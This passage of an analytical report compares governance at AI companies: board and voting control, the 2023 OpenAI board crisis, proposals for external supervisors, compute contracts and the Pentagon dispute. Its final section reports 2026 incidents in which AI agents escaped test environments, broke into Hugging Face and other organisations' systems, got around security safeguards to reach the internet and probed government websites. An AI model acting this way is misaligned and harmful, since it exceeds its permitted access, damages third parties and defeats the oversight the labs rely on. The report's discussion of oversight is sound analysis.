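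The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, headed by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, that can halt the release of a model. No published rule gives Anthropic's own safety and risk committee that much power. The OpenAI committee's independence is less certain, because when the new structure began, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including Altman. Directors who had approved a launch for the company might have to decide, for the foundation, whether the committee was right to stop it.

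One critic told Fortune that if OpenAI struggled to list its shares at a good price, he would not be surprised to see it ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement. The attorneys general could refuse, which makes these terms harder to change than a voluntary safety framework.

Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta, according to its 2025 proxy statement, but most of his shares carry ten votes each. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control Alphabet through a similar class of shares. They don't manage the company, and executives above Demis Hassabis at DeepMind can reverse his decisions without a shareholder vote. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had rejected DeepMind's long effort to gain more independence.

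SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and raised $75 billion in its June listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Only holders of SpaceX's high-vote shares can remove Musk as chief executive, and he owns most of those shares. The Straits Times contrasts this arrangement with Anthropic's, in which power is spread among seven people. The difference is real, although the seven have been close colleagues since they left OpenAI in 2020.

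### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI and owed investors no duty to make a profit. Its six members were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Any four members could dismiss Altman.

Much of what the public knows about their reasons comes from *Musk v. OpenAI*. In a deposition for that case in October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He wrote a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever acknowledged relying on second-hand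 accounts that he had not checked with everyone concerned.

The four directors dismissed Altman in a video call at noon on Friday 17 November. They publicly accused him of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no example. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the dismissal only shortly before the announcement. The directors made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned that evening, and three senior researchers followed.

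Investors spent Saturday pressing for Altman's return. Over the weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea, that other directors were more supportive, and that practical obstacles soon ended it.

Altman returned to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate. By then Murati wanted him reinstated, so the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft.

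By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Sutskever also signed it and publicly expressed regret for his part in the dismissal. He said in his deposition that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

Late on Tuesday 21 November the directors agreed to take Altman back. Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. In March 2024 a law firm hired to review the events concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then rejoined the board.

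Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, sued in 2024, claiming that its leaders had turned a charity into a business for private gain. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. In May an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted the finding. Musk said he would appeal. Because the case was decided on timing, the court did not rule on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity or whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman.

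Sutskever's testimony is partial. He testified almost two years later, when he ran a rival company and still had a financial interest in OpenAI. Musk's lawyers also chose their questions to support a claim about money and charity, not to find out how a board should oversee a chief executive.

### Why the power to dismiss failed

The directors kept their legal power. After Sutskever changed sides, the three outside directors could still have refused to resign, and Altman would have had no vote to remove them. But they would then have controlled a company with hardly any staff.

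The employees had strong reasons to act together. The crisis threatened a planned deal that would have let them sell some of their shares at a price valuing OpenAI at $86 billion. An employee who quit alone would have lost a job and achieved nothing. Once Microsoft had offered to hire everyone and most colleagues had signed, staying with the few who remained was riskier than leaving. Some of the 700 may have signed for that reason rather than because they thought Altman had been honest.

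Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use its technology, so it could offer the staff somewhere to continue nearly the same work. Few other companies could have done so, and without that offer their threat to leave would have been much weaker.

The directors made their position worse by not securing a successor who would stand by the decision and by never giving the staff an example of what Altman had done. They may have kept silent out of caution about legal claims and about exposing Murati, but this left employees to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation they could not assess. A board that wanted to dismiss a chief executive over safety would face the same problem if the evidence were secret.

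Anthropic's trust could meet similar resistance. Its employees own shares in a listed company that was worth around $2 trillion on its first day, and most could sell only a small part of their holdings at once. A sudden dismissal could cost them a lot of money within minutes. They may also have a formal vote through Class E, whereas OpenAI's staff had only a letter. More than 90% of OpenAI's staff signed it, so even a rule requiring nine-tenths of employees to agree would not have protected the directors.

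Founders do not always win such disputes. In 2017 Travis Kalanick resigned as chief executive of Uber after major investors demanded it, although he and his allies held enough votes to resist. In both this case and the failed dismissal, the side with formal power gave way because it needed its opponents' cooperation.

### Arguments for and against concentrated control

One argument for concentrated control is that a founder who can't be outvoted can make expensive decisions for safety. On listing day, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe, adding, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). With an ordinary share structure, investors who disliked a long pause could elect directors who would end it. The prospectus warns that the present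 structure makes it harder to remove directors or take over the company (UA.News, *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*).

I think this is the best argument for concentrated control, but it applies just as well to a founder who wants to race. Investors who feared a dangerous launch could not stop it either. Voting control also doesn't remove every commercial pressure. Anthropic still has to pay for its computing capacity and keep researchers whose wealth is mostly in its shares.

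Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders can usually keep control only when investors are eager to buy, so the companies with more than one class may have done better because they were stronger to begin with, rather than because of their share structure.

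Supporters expect one leader, or a small group with shared aims, to decide faster and more consistently. The microcomputer studies gave only limited support for the claim about speed, since some autocrats decided slowly. Consistency is a more plausible benefit, because a five-year safety programme is unlikely to survive if each new majority of directors changes its purpose. Anthropic's founders have stayed together for more than five years, which is unusual in this industry.

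The same consistency is dangerous if the shared belief is wrong. In its prospectus, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic makes recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. If that judgement is mistaken, seven people who built the company around it may be slow to notice, and outside shareholders can't make them reconsider. At xAI, the strategy depends on the beliefs of one person, Elon Musk, who also runs SpaceX and Tesla.

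Meta is an example of a controlled company ignoring a warning. The Straits Times reports that Meta resisted for years when shareholder activists raised concerns about children's safety at annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over those concerns. The activists could not have won a vote against Zuckerberg. But a company with dispersed shareholders might not have acted sooner, because many of those shareholders would have opposed the activists too.

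Staff may also keep quiet if one person controls their careers and nobody can overrule him. At least some staff at Anthropic speak openly. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that tests whether the company's safety methods hold up, has publicly put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He still works there, which suggests that Anthropic tolerates dissent, but tolerating dissent is easier than letting it change a decision.

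It would make sense to let a founder stop a dangerous project alone but require other people's agreement to start one, because a mistaken launch can be much harder to undo than a mistaken delay. Most voting structures give the founder the same power over both decisions.

### Three questions about who can say no

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies publicly answer three questions. Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

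A good answer to each question must include a named person, the date the arrangement began, a number that someone else can measure, and a way to stop work that somebody has used or tested. The researchers would accept "we have not yet stopped anything" as an honest reply. They consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative than the number of stops, because frequent stops could mean either good supervision or careless earlier work.

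At Meta and xAI, the person accountable for approving a decision is easy to identify, but no one can permanently block what he wants. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework assigns decisions to committees without naming an officer, so an outsider can't identify who is accountable for approving a decision or who can block it. Anthropic's policy requires both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve a decision to go ahead, which should let the officer block it. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a case in which the officer or committee stopped something the chief executive wanted, which would be the important test of their power. Anthropic did decide to delay a training run, but its chief executive supported the delay, so it doesn't show whether the officer can overrule him.

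Rosenbacke and colleagues admire rocket launches, where a single "no-go" holds the countdown. But this rule can also stop safe launches. Suppose five people review each launch independently. Each notices a serious danger half of the time and wrongly objects to a safe launch 10% of the time. If one objection is enough, they stop 97% of dangerous launches but also 41% of safe ones. If three must object, they stop only 50% of dangerous launches and fewer than 1% of safe ones. A company could reasonably let one person impose a short delay and require more people to extend it. It would reserve the single-objection rule for steps it can't reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.

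Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. These evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare them with bank supervisors, who have three advantages: the bank does not choose whether to pay them, they can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and as a last resort they can freeze a product or block a dividend. The researchers propose a fund shared by the companies to pay AI supervisors, and a contract that lets the supervisors halt a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run.

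The paper finds that no lab has described anyone outside the company who can stop it from acting. That is slightly too strong for OpenAI, because the two attorneys general could go to court if the company broke the 2025 agreement, though they would probably be too slow to prevent a particular launch. Bank supervision is also an imperfect model. Swiss regulators had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers, but they never used the strongest ones before the bank collapsed in 2023.

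For the third question, the researchers want each company to publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to complete a review with a scope fixed in advance. If checking keeps taking longer than building, the company may be starting new models before it has understood the problems in the last one, a backlog the researchers call review debt. Neither the building time nor the review time proves that a model is safe. METR took 11 weeks to assess Anthropic's research pace, while new Opus versions arrived about every two months. The assessment covered the company's overall progress, so it doesn't directly measure how long one model takes to check.

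A faster review would not have been enough in OpenAI's case. Its engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised network traffic in May 2026, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that companies record the time between the first sign of a problem and an adequate assessment of it. They also propose that each company state in advance which checks must be complete before the next step, and that the supervisor publish any exception.

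The researchers support their gradual approach with a survey of fifty older safeguards, such as referees, countersignatures and bank supervision. Almost all of them began as a single rule that one party adopted alone. But the survey, like the study of microcomputer firms, covers mainly survivors, so it would miss companies that published a modest first rule and stopped there. Publishing names can also make people defensive, like a surgeon who refuses the sickest patients to protect his record. The researchers propose judging whether the person weighed the evidence and replied to warnings, whatever the outcome. That seems fair, as long as the reviewers don't work for the chief executive whose decision they are judging.

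## Memos and interviews: changing priorities and buying computing power

Charters set out who may make decisions, but outsiders depend on leaked memos, interviews and former employees' recollections to learn how those people usually decide. These sources cover commercial decisions most fully. OpenAI changed its priorities within days in December 2025, while Anthropic was short of computing capacity for much of 2026 and would have needed to order more at least a year earlier.

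### OpenAI's "code red"

Google released its Gemini 3 model on 18 November 2025 and put it straight into products with billions of users. Gemini already had 650 million monthly users, while ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. On 1 December, 13 days later, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he had warned them of "rough vibes" in an earlier memo.

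Altman postponed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI’s ‘code red’ forces slowdown in health AI agents*. He moved staff to ChatGPT, encouraged temporary transfers between teams and had the teams working on it hold daily calls. Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy After Altman Issues ‘Code Red’ to Improve ChatGPT Quality* adds that red was OpenAI's highest alert level and followed yellow and orange alerts about dissatisfied users.

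The memo is well sourced. The Information reported it first, the Wall Street Journal saw a copy, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed it with unnamed people who knew about it. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, then discussed the code red on stage. The details are less certain. MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025) says Altman wanted to improve personalisation, image generation, speed and reliability, but Bloomberg reports that he did not specify which fixes should come first. He may have named areas and left the fixes to the teams. The source for the earlier alerts is second-hand and weaker, and OpenAI has not published how many people it moved.

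OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo. Altman had written in the memo that a new reasoning model would come out the following week and had already beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests, so OpenAI must have trained it before the code red. The code red can therefore hardly explain what the model could do, though it may have changed when the model came out and how well the product around it worked.

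It is also unclear exactly when the code red ended. On 9 December Lightcap called it "a way of forcing company focus" and promised that OpenAI would come out of it (Nusca, 2025, *What OpenAI's 'code red' will accomplish*). Two days later Altman told CNBC that he expected it to be over by January. On the Big Technology podcast that month, he described code reds as fairly routine efforts lasting six to eight weeks and said that Gemini 3 had done less damage than he had feared. OpenAI does not seem to have announced an end date. The code red briefly delayed advertising in ChatGPT, which OpenAI began testing on 9 February, ten weeks after the memo.

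Altman's decision resembles a trigger, except that he apparently chose the threshold after seeing Gemini 3. If he also set a condition for ending the code red, it has not become public. Without such a condition, a leader can declare success whenever it suits him, and staff cannot tell when their old projects will resume.

Google's own alarm followed the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Sundar Pichai has since said that Google would probably have launched a chatbot a few months later anyway, but that its product still had too many problems. Goldman attributes the "code red" to him, though he told the New York Times podcast Hard Fork in 2023 that he had not issued one himself. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, but needed nearly three years to catch up and put OpenAI on the defensive with Gemini 3.

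### The turn to coding and business customers

By March 2026 OpenAI was more worried about Anthropic. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told employees that Altman and the research chief, Mark Chen, were reconsidering which areas to expand and which to cut. She wanted to concentrate on productivity, particularly for businesses, and described Anthropic's progress as a wake-up call. CTech's *Code red*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's account, quotes her saying that OpenAI was "acting as if it's a code red". She also doubted that declaring codes for everything made sense.

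OpenAI had spent 2025 launching a video app called Sora, a web browser, shopping tools and a hardware project. Altman described this as a bet on a series of start-ups. Current and former employees told the Journal that it caused confusion, and that managers often moved computing power between teams at the last minute. The Sora team was part of the research division, although it was responsible for a major consumer product. On 24 March OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, about six months after the app reached the top of Apple's download chart.

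Within four months, OpenAI had put its consumer chatbot ahead of everything else and then turned towards coding and business customers. This may have been a sensible response to new information. By February, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year). But Claude was already popular with business customers when Altman wrote the December memo. OpenAI may instead have been responding to whichever rival had most recently alarmed it. The public accounts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because none of them includes the sales figures or forecasts Altman had on either occasion.

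The employees' complaints fit both explanations. Because they are anonymous, readers can't tell how many people complained or whether those people's own projects had lost out. The complaints do suggest that fast decisions can waste work. When a manager takes machines from a team halfway through an experiment, the team may have to repeat the work, and studies of fast decisions can miss this if they time only the decision.

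### Routine planning

Most priorities change without a declared emergency. *Reflections on OpenAI*, an essay Calvin French-Owen published in July 2025 after leaving the company, where he had been an engineer for about a year, describes how this happened there. When he arrived in May 2024 and asked about the plan for the next quarter, colleagues told him there wasn't one, though OpenAI later began to write them. Researchers mostly chose their own problems. Several small groups had built prototypes of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, before the company decided to launch one. His team then took seven weeks to get from the first lines of code to the public release. When it needed more engineers, two joined from the ChatGPT team the next day.

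His account is better evidence than the anonymous complaints about the same company because it is first-hand and he put his name to it. But he mainly saw one team, whose product succeeded. An engineer on one of the abandoned prototypes might have called the same freedom a waste of effort.

In April 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, described the company's planning from a leader's perspective on Lenny's Podcast. OpenAI had a strategy for about a year ahead and a more detailed roadmap for each quarter, but he did not expect the company to ship what the roadmap listed. He thought planning was still useful because it made teams agree on their goals. The two accounts are compatible if leaders set the broad direction and let small teams change the details between reviews.

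Product teams also have to decide which model to design for. If they design for today's model, a better one may be out before they finish. Weil advised developers to keep going if their product almost worked, because the next model would probably make it work. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, gave similar advice in interviews in early 2026. He designs for the model he expects in about six months and accepts that the product will be mediocre until then. Early versions of Claude Code wrote only a small part of his code, but it became much more useful as the models improved.

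A team can use the four-month doubling time to choose a target. If today's model can reliably do a 20-minute job and the product needs a one-hour job, the trend suggests a wait of about six months. If the product needs a full day's work, the team is probably too early. But the trend is an average over many tasks, and a model can get much better at coding without getting better at what a particular product needs. Interviews may also make such bets look safer than they are, because interviewers tend to invite people whose bets paid off. A cautious team could keep a list of tasks that the current model fails, test every new model on them, and drop the product if two releases in a row bring no improvement.

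Anthropic's draft prospectus describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of model releases as necessary to stay competitive, because new models bring in usage and revenue, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. One team finishes a model while another works on its successor, so a decision to slow down affects several products at once. Safety research competes with this work for compute and skilled people. In a sample week in July, Anthropic gave safety research 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development. One week may not be typical, and Anthropic chose both the week and the definition of safety.

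### Buying compute before demand is known

A company can reassign an engineer overnight, but building and reserving data centres takes a year or two. In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei explained how he thinks about the size of an order for computing power. Anthropic started the year with annualised revenue of about $10 billion, after growing roughly tenfold a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. To have enough computing power for $1 trillion in revenue, he would have to place the order immediately, and it would cost $1 trillion a year for five years.

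Amodei said that if revenue then came to only $800 billion, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. That seems exaggerated, because a company with that much revenue could probably borrow money or resell some of its capacity. His other examples are more convincing. Revenue at the end of 2027 would be $250 billion if it grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or $100 billion if tenfold growth came a year late, and neither could cover a bill of $1 trillion a year. Because ordering too much could bankrupt Anthropic, Amodei ordered less and accepted that it might have to turn customers away, as the newsvendor rule would recommend.

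The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that Amodei expected AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, and so should be buying far more computing power. Patel argued that such an AI would be worth trillions and could improve itself, and that the case for buying more was especially strong if a competitor was doing so. Amodei replied that the world could not yet produce that much compute, and that a competitor who bought it too early might go bankrupt before benefiting. He was also confident that such AI would arrive but unsure when. A buyer with fixed payments can go bankrupt if the technology arrives a year later than expected.

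Amodei then used a simplified company to show what a forecasting error does. The company pays $100 billion a year for compute, and every dollar of compute that customers use brings in three dollars. Whatever customers don't use goes to research. If customers use *S* billion dollars' worth, profit in billions is

3 × *S* − 100.

| Compute customers use ($ billion) | Revenue ($ billion) | Profit ($ billion) | Compute left for research ($ billion) |
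|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | −40 | 80 |
| 33.3 | 100 | 0 | 66.7 |
| 50 | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 210 | 110 | 30 |

The company in Amodei's example plans for the $50 billion row. If demand is higher than expected, the company makes more money but has little compute left for research. If demand is lower, it has plenty of compute for research but may make a loss. Amodei said the company would stop being profitable if demand fell below $50 billion, but by his figures it would break even at about $33 billion, so it has more room for error than he suggested.

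A company in this industry can therefore make a high profit because its executives ordered too little computing power, or a loss because they ordered too much. An investor who judged a chief executive by one year's profit would reward ordering too little, which leaves researchers short of computing power.

Amodei also thinks each addition to research compute helps less than the last. Raising the research share from 50% to 70% gives researchers 1.4 times as much compute, which makes only a modest difference to the model. If he is right, spare capacity loses value as the surplus grows, which weakens the theory section's argument for a very large order.

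### Planning for tenfold growth and getting more

Demand then grew faster than in any scenario Anthropic had planned for. At a developer conference on 6 May, Amodei said that revenue and usage had grown 80-fold on an annualised basis in the first quarter. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had planned for tenfold growth and that he called the surge "too hard to handle".

The size of the error depends on which of Amodei's statements one uses. In a fuller quotation in CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*, he says Anthropic planned for a range from only a little growth to tenfold growth. In February he had said that the capacity Anthropic had bought would cover strong growth but not a full tenfold increase, the top of that range.

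On the other hand, "80-fold" makes the gap sound larger than it was. Growth of 80-fold a year is about threefold in a quarter (80^¼ ≈ 2.99), and growth of tenfold a year is about 1.8-fold. After three months, demand was therefore about two thirds above the top of the planned range. It would have been eight times as high only if the same pace had lasted all year. The 80-fold rate roughly matches the growth in annualised revenue that VentureBeat lists, from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion in March and $30 billion in April. OpenAI has argued internally that the $30 billion is about $8 billion too high because of how Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies, but that would affect the growth rate only if the share of such sales had changed.

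In April Anthropic admitted that demand was straining its infrastructure and making its service less reliable for customers at busy times. Most of the capacity it had ordered from Amazon, Google and others would not arrive until late 2026 or early 2027. On the day of the conference, it announced that it would rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips.

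SpaceX had spare capacity to relieve Anthropic's shortage because xAI had overestimated how much Grok's users would need. Anthropic had little reason to expect this when it made its plans, since Musk had been among its harshest critics. In a future shortage, every large data centre may be full. Short-term compute also usually costs more per unit, as Tom's Hardware notes.

Growth had slowed by the third quarter. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for that quarter at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, or about 4.4-fold growth a year. He blames weaker models and stronger competition, and a shortage of compute may also have limited sales. If Anthropic had extrapolated from the first quarter and ordered enough compute for 80-fold growth, the mistake would have been far more expensive than the one it was trying to correct.

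### Anthropic's contracts and OpenAI's plans

Anthropic nevertheless raised its minimum purchase commitments, not counting equipment leases, from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion by the end of June, according to Tom's Hardware. It then signed roughly another $245 billion in minimums, this time including leases. Press totals vary because they count different things.

| Published in 2026 | Total | What it counts |
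|---|---|---|
| September | At least $518 billion | Spending over a decade, from a draft prospectus seen by Reuters |
| Late October | $782 billion to $807 billion | Tom's Hardware's sum of minimums, maximums and estimates |
| 2 November | $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total of contractual obligations |
| 10 November | $900.9 billion | The same total, updated |

The familiar figure of about $800 billion is therefore out of date. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that Anthropic's own total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion the company expects to pay under arrangements without fixed amounts.

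Few of the contracts are easy to leave. Anthropic can abandon its $161.2 billion of equipment leases with the chip designer Broadcom only if Broadcom defaults. It owes Google at least $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, unless the supplier seriously breaches the contract. The main exception is the SpaceX deal, which is worth up to $120.5 billion, only about 15% of the total that Tom's Hardware calculated. Anthropic can leave that deal with 90 days' notice, but only after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. At the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month, it would owe about $9.3 billion for the notice period.

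Anthropic's income is less secure. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Delays are also a risk, because Anthropic can't serve customers who want to pay if the machines arrive late, and it pays for idle machines if customers come later than expected, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026).

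About half of the $900.9 billion in contracts falls due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That is about $450 billion in a little over four years, or roughly $106 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $67 billion a year, so revenue would have to grow by nearly 60% just to match the average payment, before salaries and other costs. Anthropic forecasts revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. It also had $131 billion on hand before it listed its shares, well above the $70.7 billion due in the first year. A bad year would hurt Anthropic but probably would not bankrupt it, though several bad years could.

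OpenAI has revised its plans in public. In November 2025 Altman wrote on X that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, so the second may not be the large cut that many readers took it for. If OpenAI expected to spend most of the $1.4 trillion in the later years, $600 billion by 2030 could be part of the same plan. Altman's figure came directly from the person responsible, but his short post did not separate binding contracts from intentions. OpenAI has published no table of obligations like Anthropic's.

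In the February interview, Amodei complained that some rivals were "YOLOing", or spending recklessly, and seemed not to have worked through the numbers in a spreadsheet. The Decoder interpreted this as a criticism of OpenAI. His remarks are weak evidence about these rivals because he could not see their calculations. By November, Anthropic's obligations through 2030 came to about three quarters of OpenAI's reported target for the same period. Anthropic's income had grown substantially by then, which may justify the larger obligations. But its exposure to a fall in demand had become much more like that of the companies Amodei had criticised.

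### The Pentagon's deadline

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense set Anthropic's leaders a deadline for a commercial decision. Anthropic's terms with the department ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. On Tuesday 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei until Friday evening to accept, and threatened to have Anthropic declared a risk to the military's supply chain.

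Amodei publicly refused on Thursday, two days after the ultimatum. On Friday, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which the department made formal in March. xAI had already accepted the department's terms for classified work. Altman had told OpenAI's staff on Thursday that he shared Anthropic's two limits, and late on Friday, hours after the deadline, he announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the department. He said the agreement respected both limits while allowing lawful uses.

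OpenAI revised its agreement first. On 2 March, three days after announcing it, Altman said OpenAI would add clearer language against domestic surveillance. He admitted that the company should not have rushed and that the deal had looked opportunistic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned that week, objecting that the company had announced the deal before defining its safeguards.

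Anthropic kept its two limits and sued the government on 9 March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but the litigation continued. Soon after the Friday announcements, Amodei had sent staff a memo attacking OpenAI and the administration. He apologised for its tone after it leaked.

After Amodei refused, Anthropic warned that the designation could cost it billions of dollars in revenue, and more than 100 business customers expressed doubts about staying, according to VentureBeat. But Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $11 billion between March and April, so any loss is hard to see in the totals. A slower-growing company might have found the same decision much harder. Amodei refused months before Anthropic's founders received their 50.1% of general votes, so voting control cannot explain why he felt able to do so.

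The dates in this dispute are more reliable than those of the code red, because both chief executives made their main decisions public within hours. Their explanations are less reliable, since each was also addressing the government, customers and his own staff. Anthropic had written its two limits into its terms long before the ultimatum, so that week Amodei only had to decide whether to keep them. OpenAI had to negotiate the wording of a new agreement in a few days, and Altman then had to change that wording.

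## Case reports from 2026: holding back, pausing and delaying models

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back models or stopped part of their training several times in 2026, usually giving safety as the reason. Their leaders had to weigh lost revenue and rivals' progress against dangers they could not measure well. Most of what the public knows about these decisions comes from the companies themselves.

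Anthropic had faced similar choices before. In the summer of 2022, Amodei decided not to release the first Claude and kept testing it instead. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and set off the race Amodei had hoped to avoid, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. He ordered more tests, and after almost a week the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg. Unlike in most of the 2026 decisions, the staff in 2025 had a specific question that a test could answer, so the delay was short.

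### What the companies held back

Replying to a critic on X in October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. During that time, only a limited group could use a preview version. He thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports.

OpenAI's pauses began in July, after agents it was testing left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later restored a more limited way to run code and assessed each piece of work before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

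On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out its then-unreleased model Astra reaching the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Altman still wanted a general release and hoped the extra work would not take "too long" (Fiegerman, 2026, *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*).

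On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold while researchers did smaller runs and tested their safeguards. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing Astra on 3 September. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint.

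OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, an outside testing partner had left internet access on by mistake. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, paused its riskier RL environments (the simulated settings in which models practise tasks). It announced this on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

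OpenAI paused again in September, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) links the pause to an internal model that got around security safeguards to reach the internet. The Associated Press instead linked it to incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. On 28 September, news emerged that OpenAI had halted the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns about the model's safety.

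In its best-known delay, Anthropic put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect the weights from theft. It disclosed this in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. Pretraining had not yet begun, though Hindustan Times calls the delay a pause in training. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei said the delay ran from November to January and gave better alignment as a second purpose.

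The same essay announced a trial 14-day wait before a new model that advances the frontier is used to help build its successors. Safety, security and alignment work is exempt. Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of one model and paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It nevertheless released the updates Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

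| Decision | First warning | Date | Who decided | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Mythos | Not public | February | Anthropic, by Amodei's account | About four months |
| OpenAI restricts code and internet use | Unauthorised traffic in May | July | Not public | Varied by project |
| OpenAI pauses RL and some Astra work | Hugging Face incident and Astra's test results | Announced 7 and 18 August | Not public; Altman defended it | Two weeks for RL; largest run on hold until 28 August |
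| Anthropic pauses riskier RL environments | OpenAI's disclosure in July | Announced 31 August | Not public | Several weeks |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models | A model's unauthorised internet access | September | Not public | No public end date |
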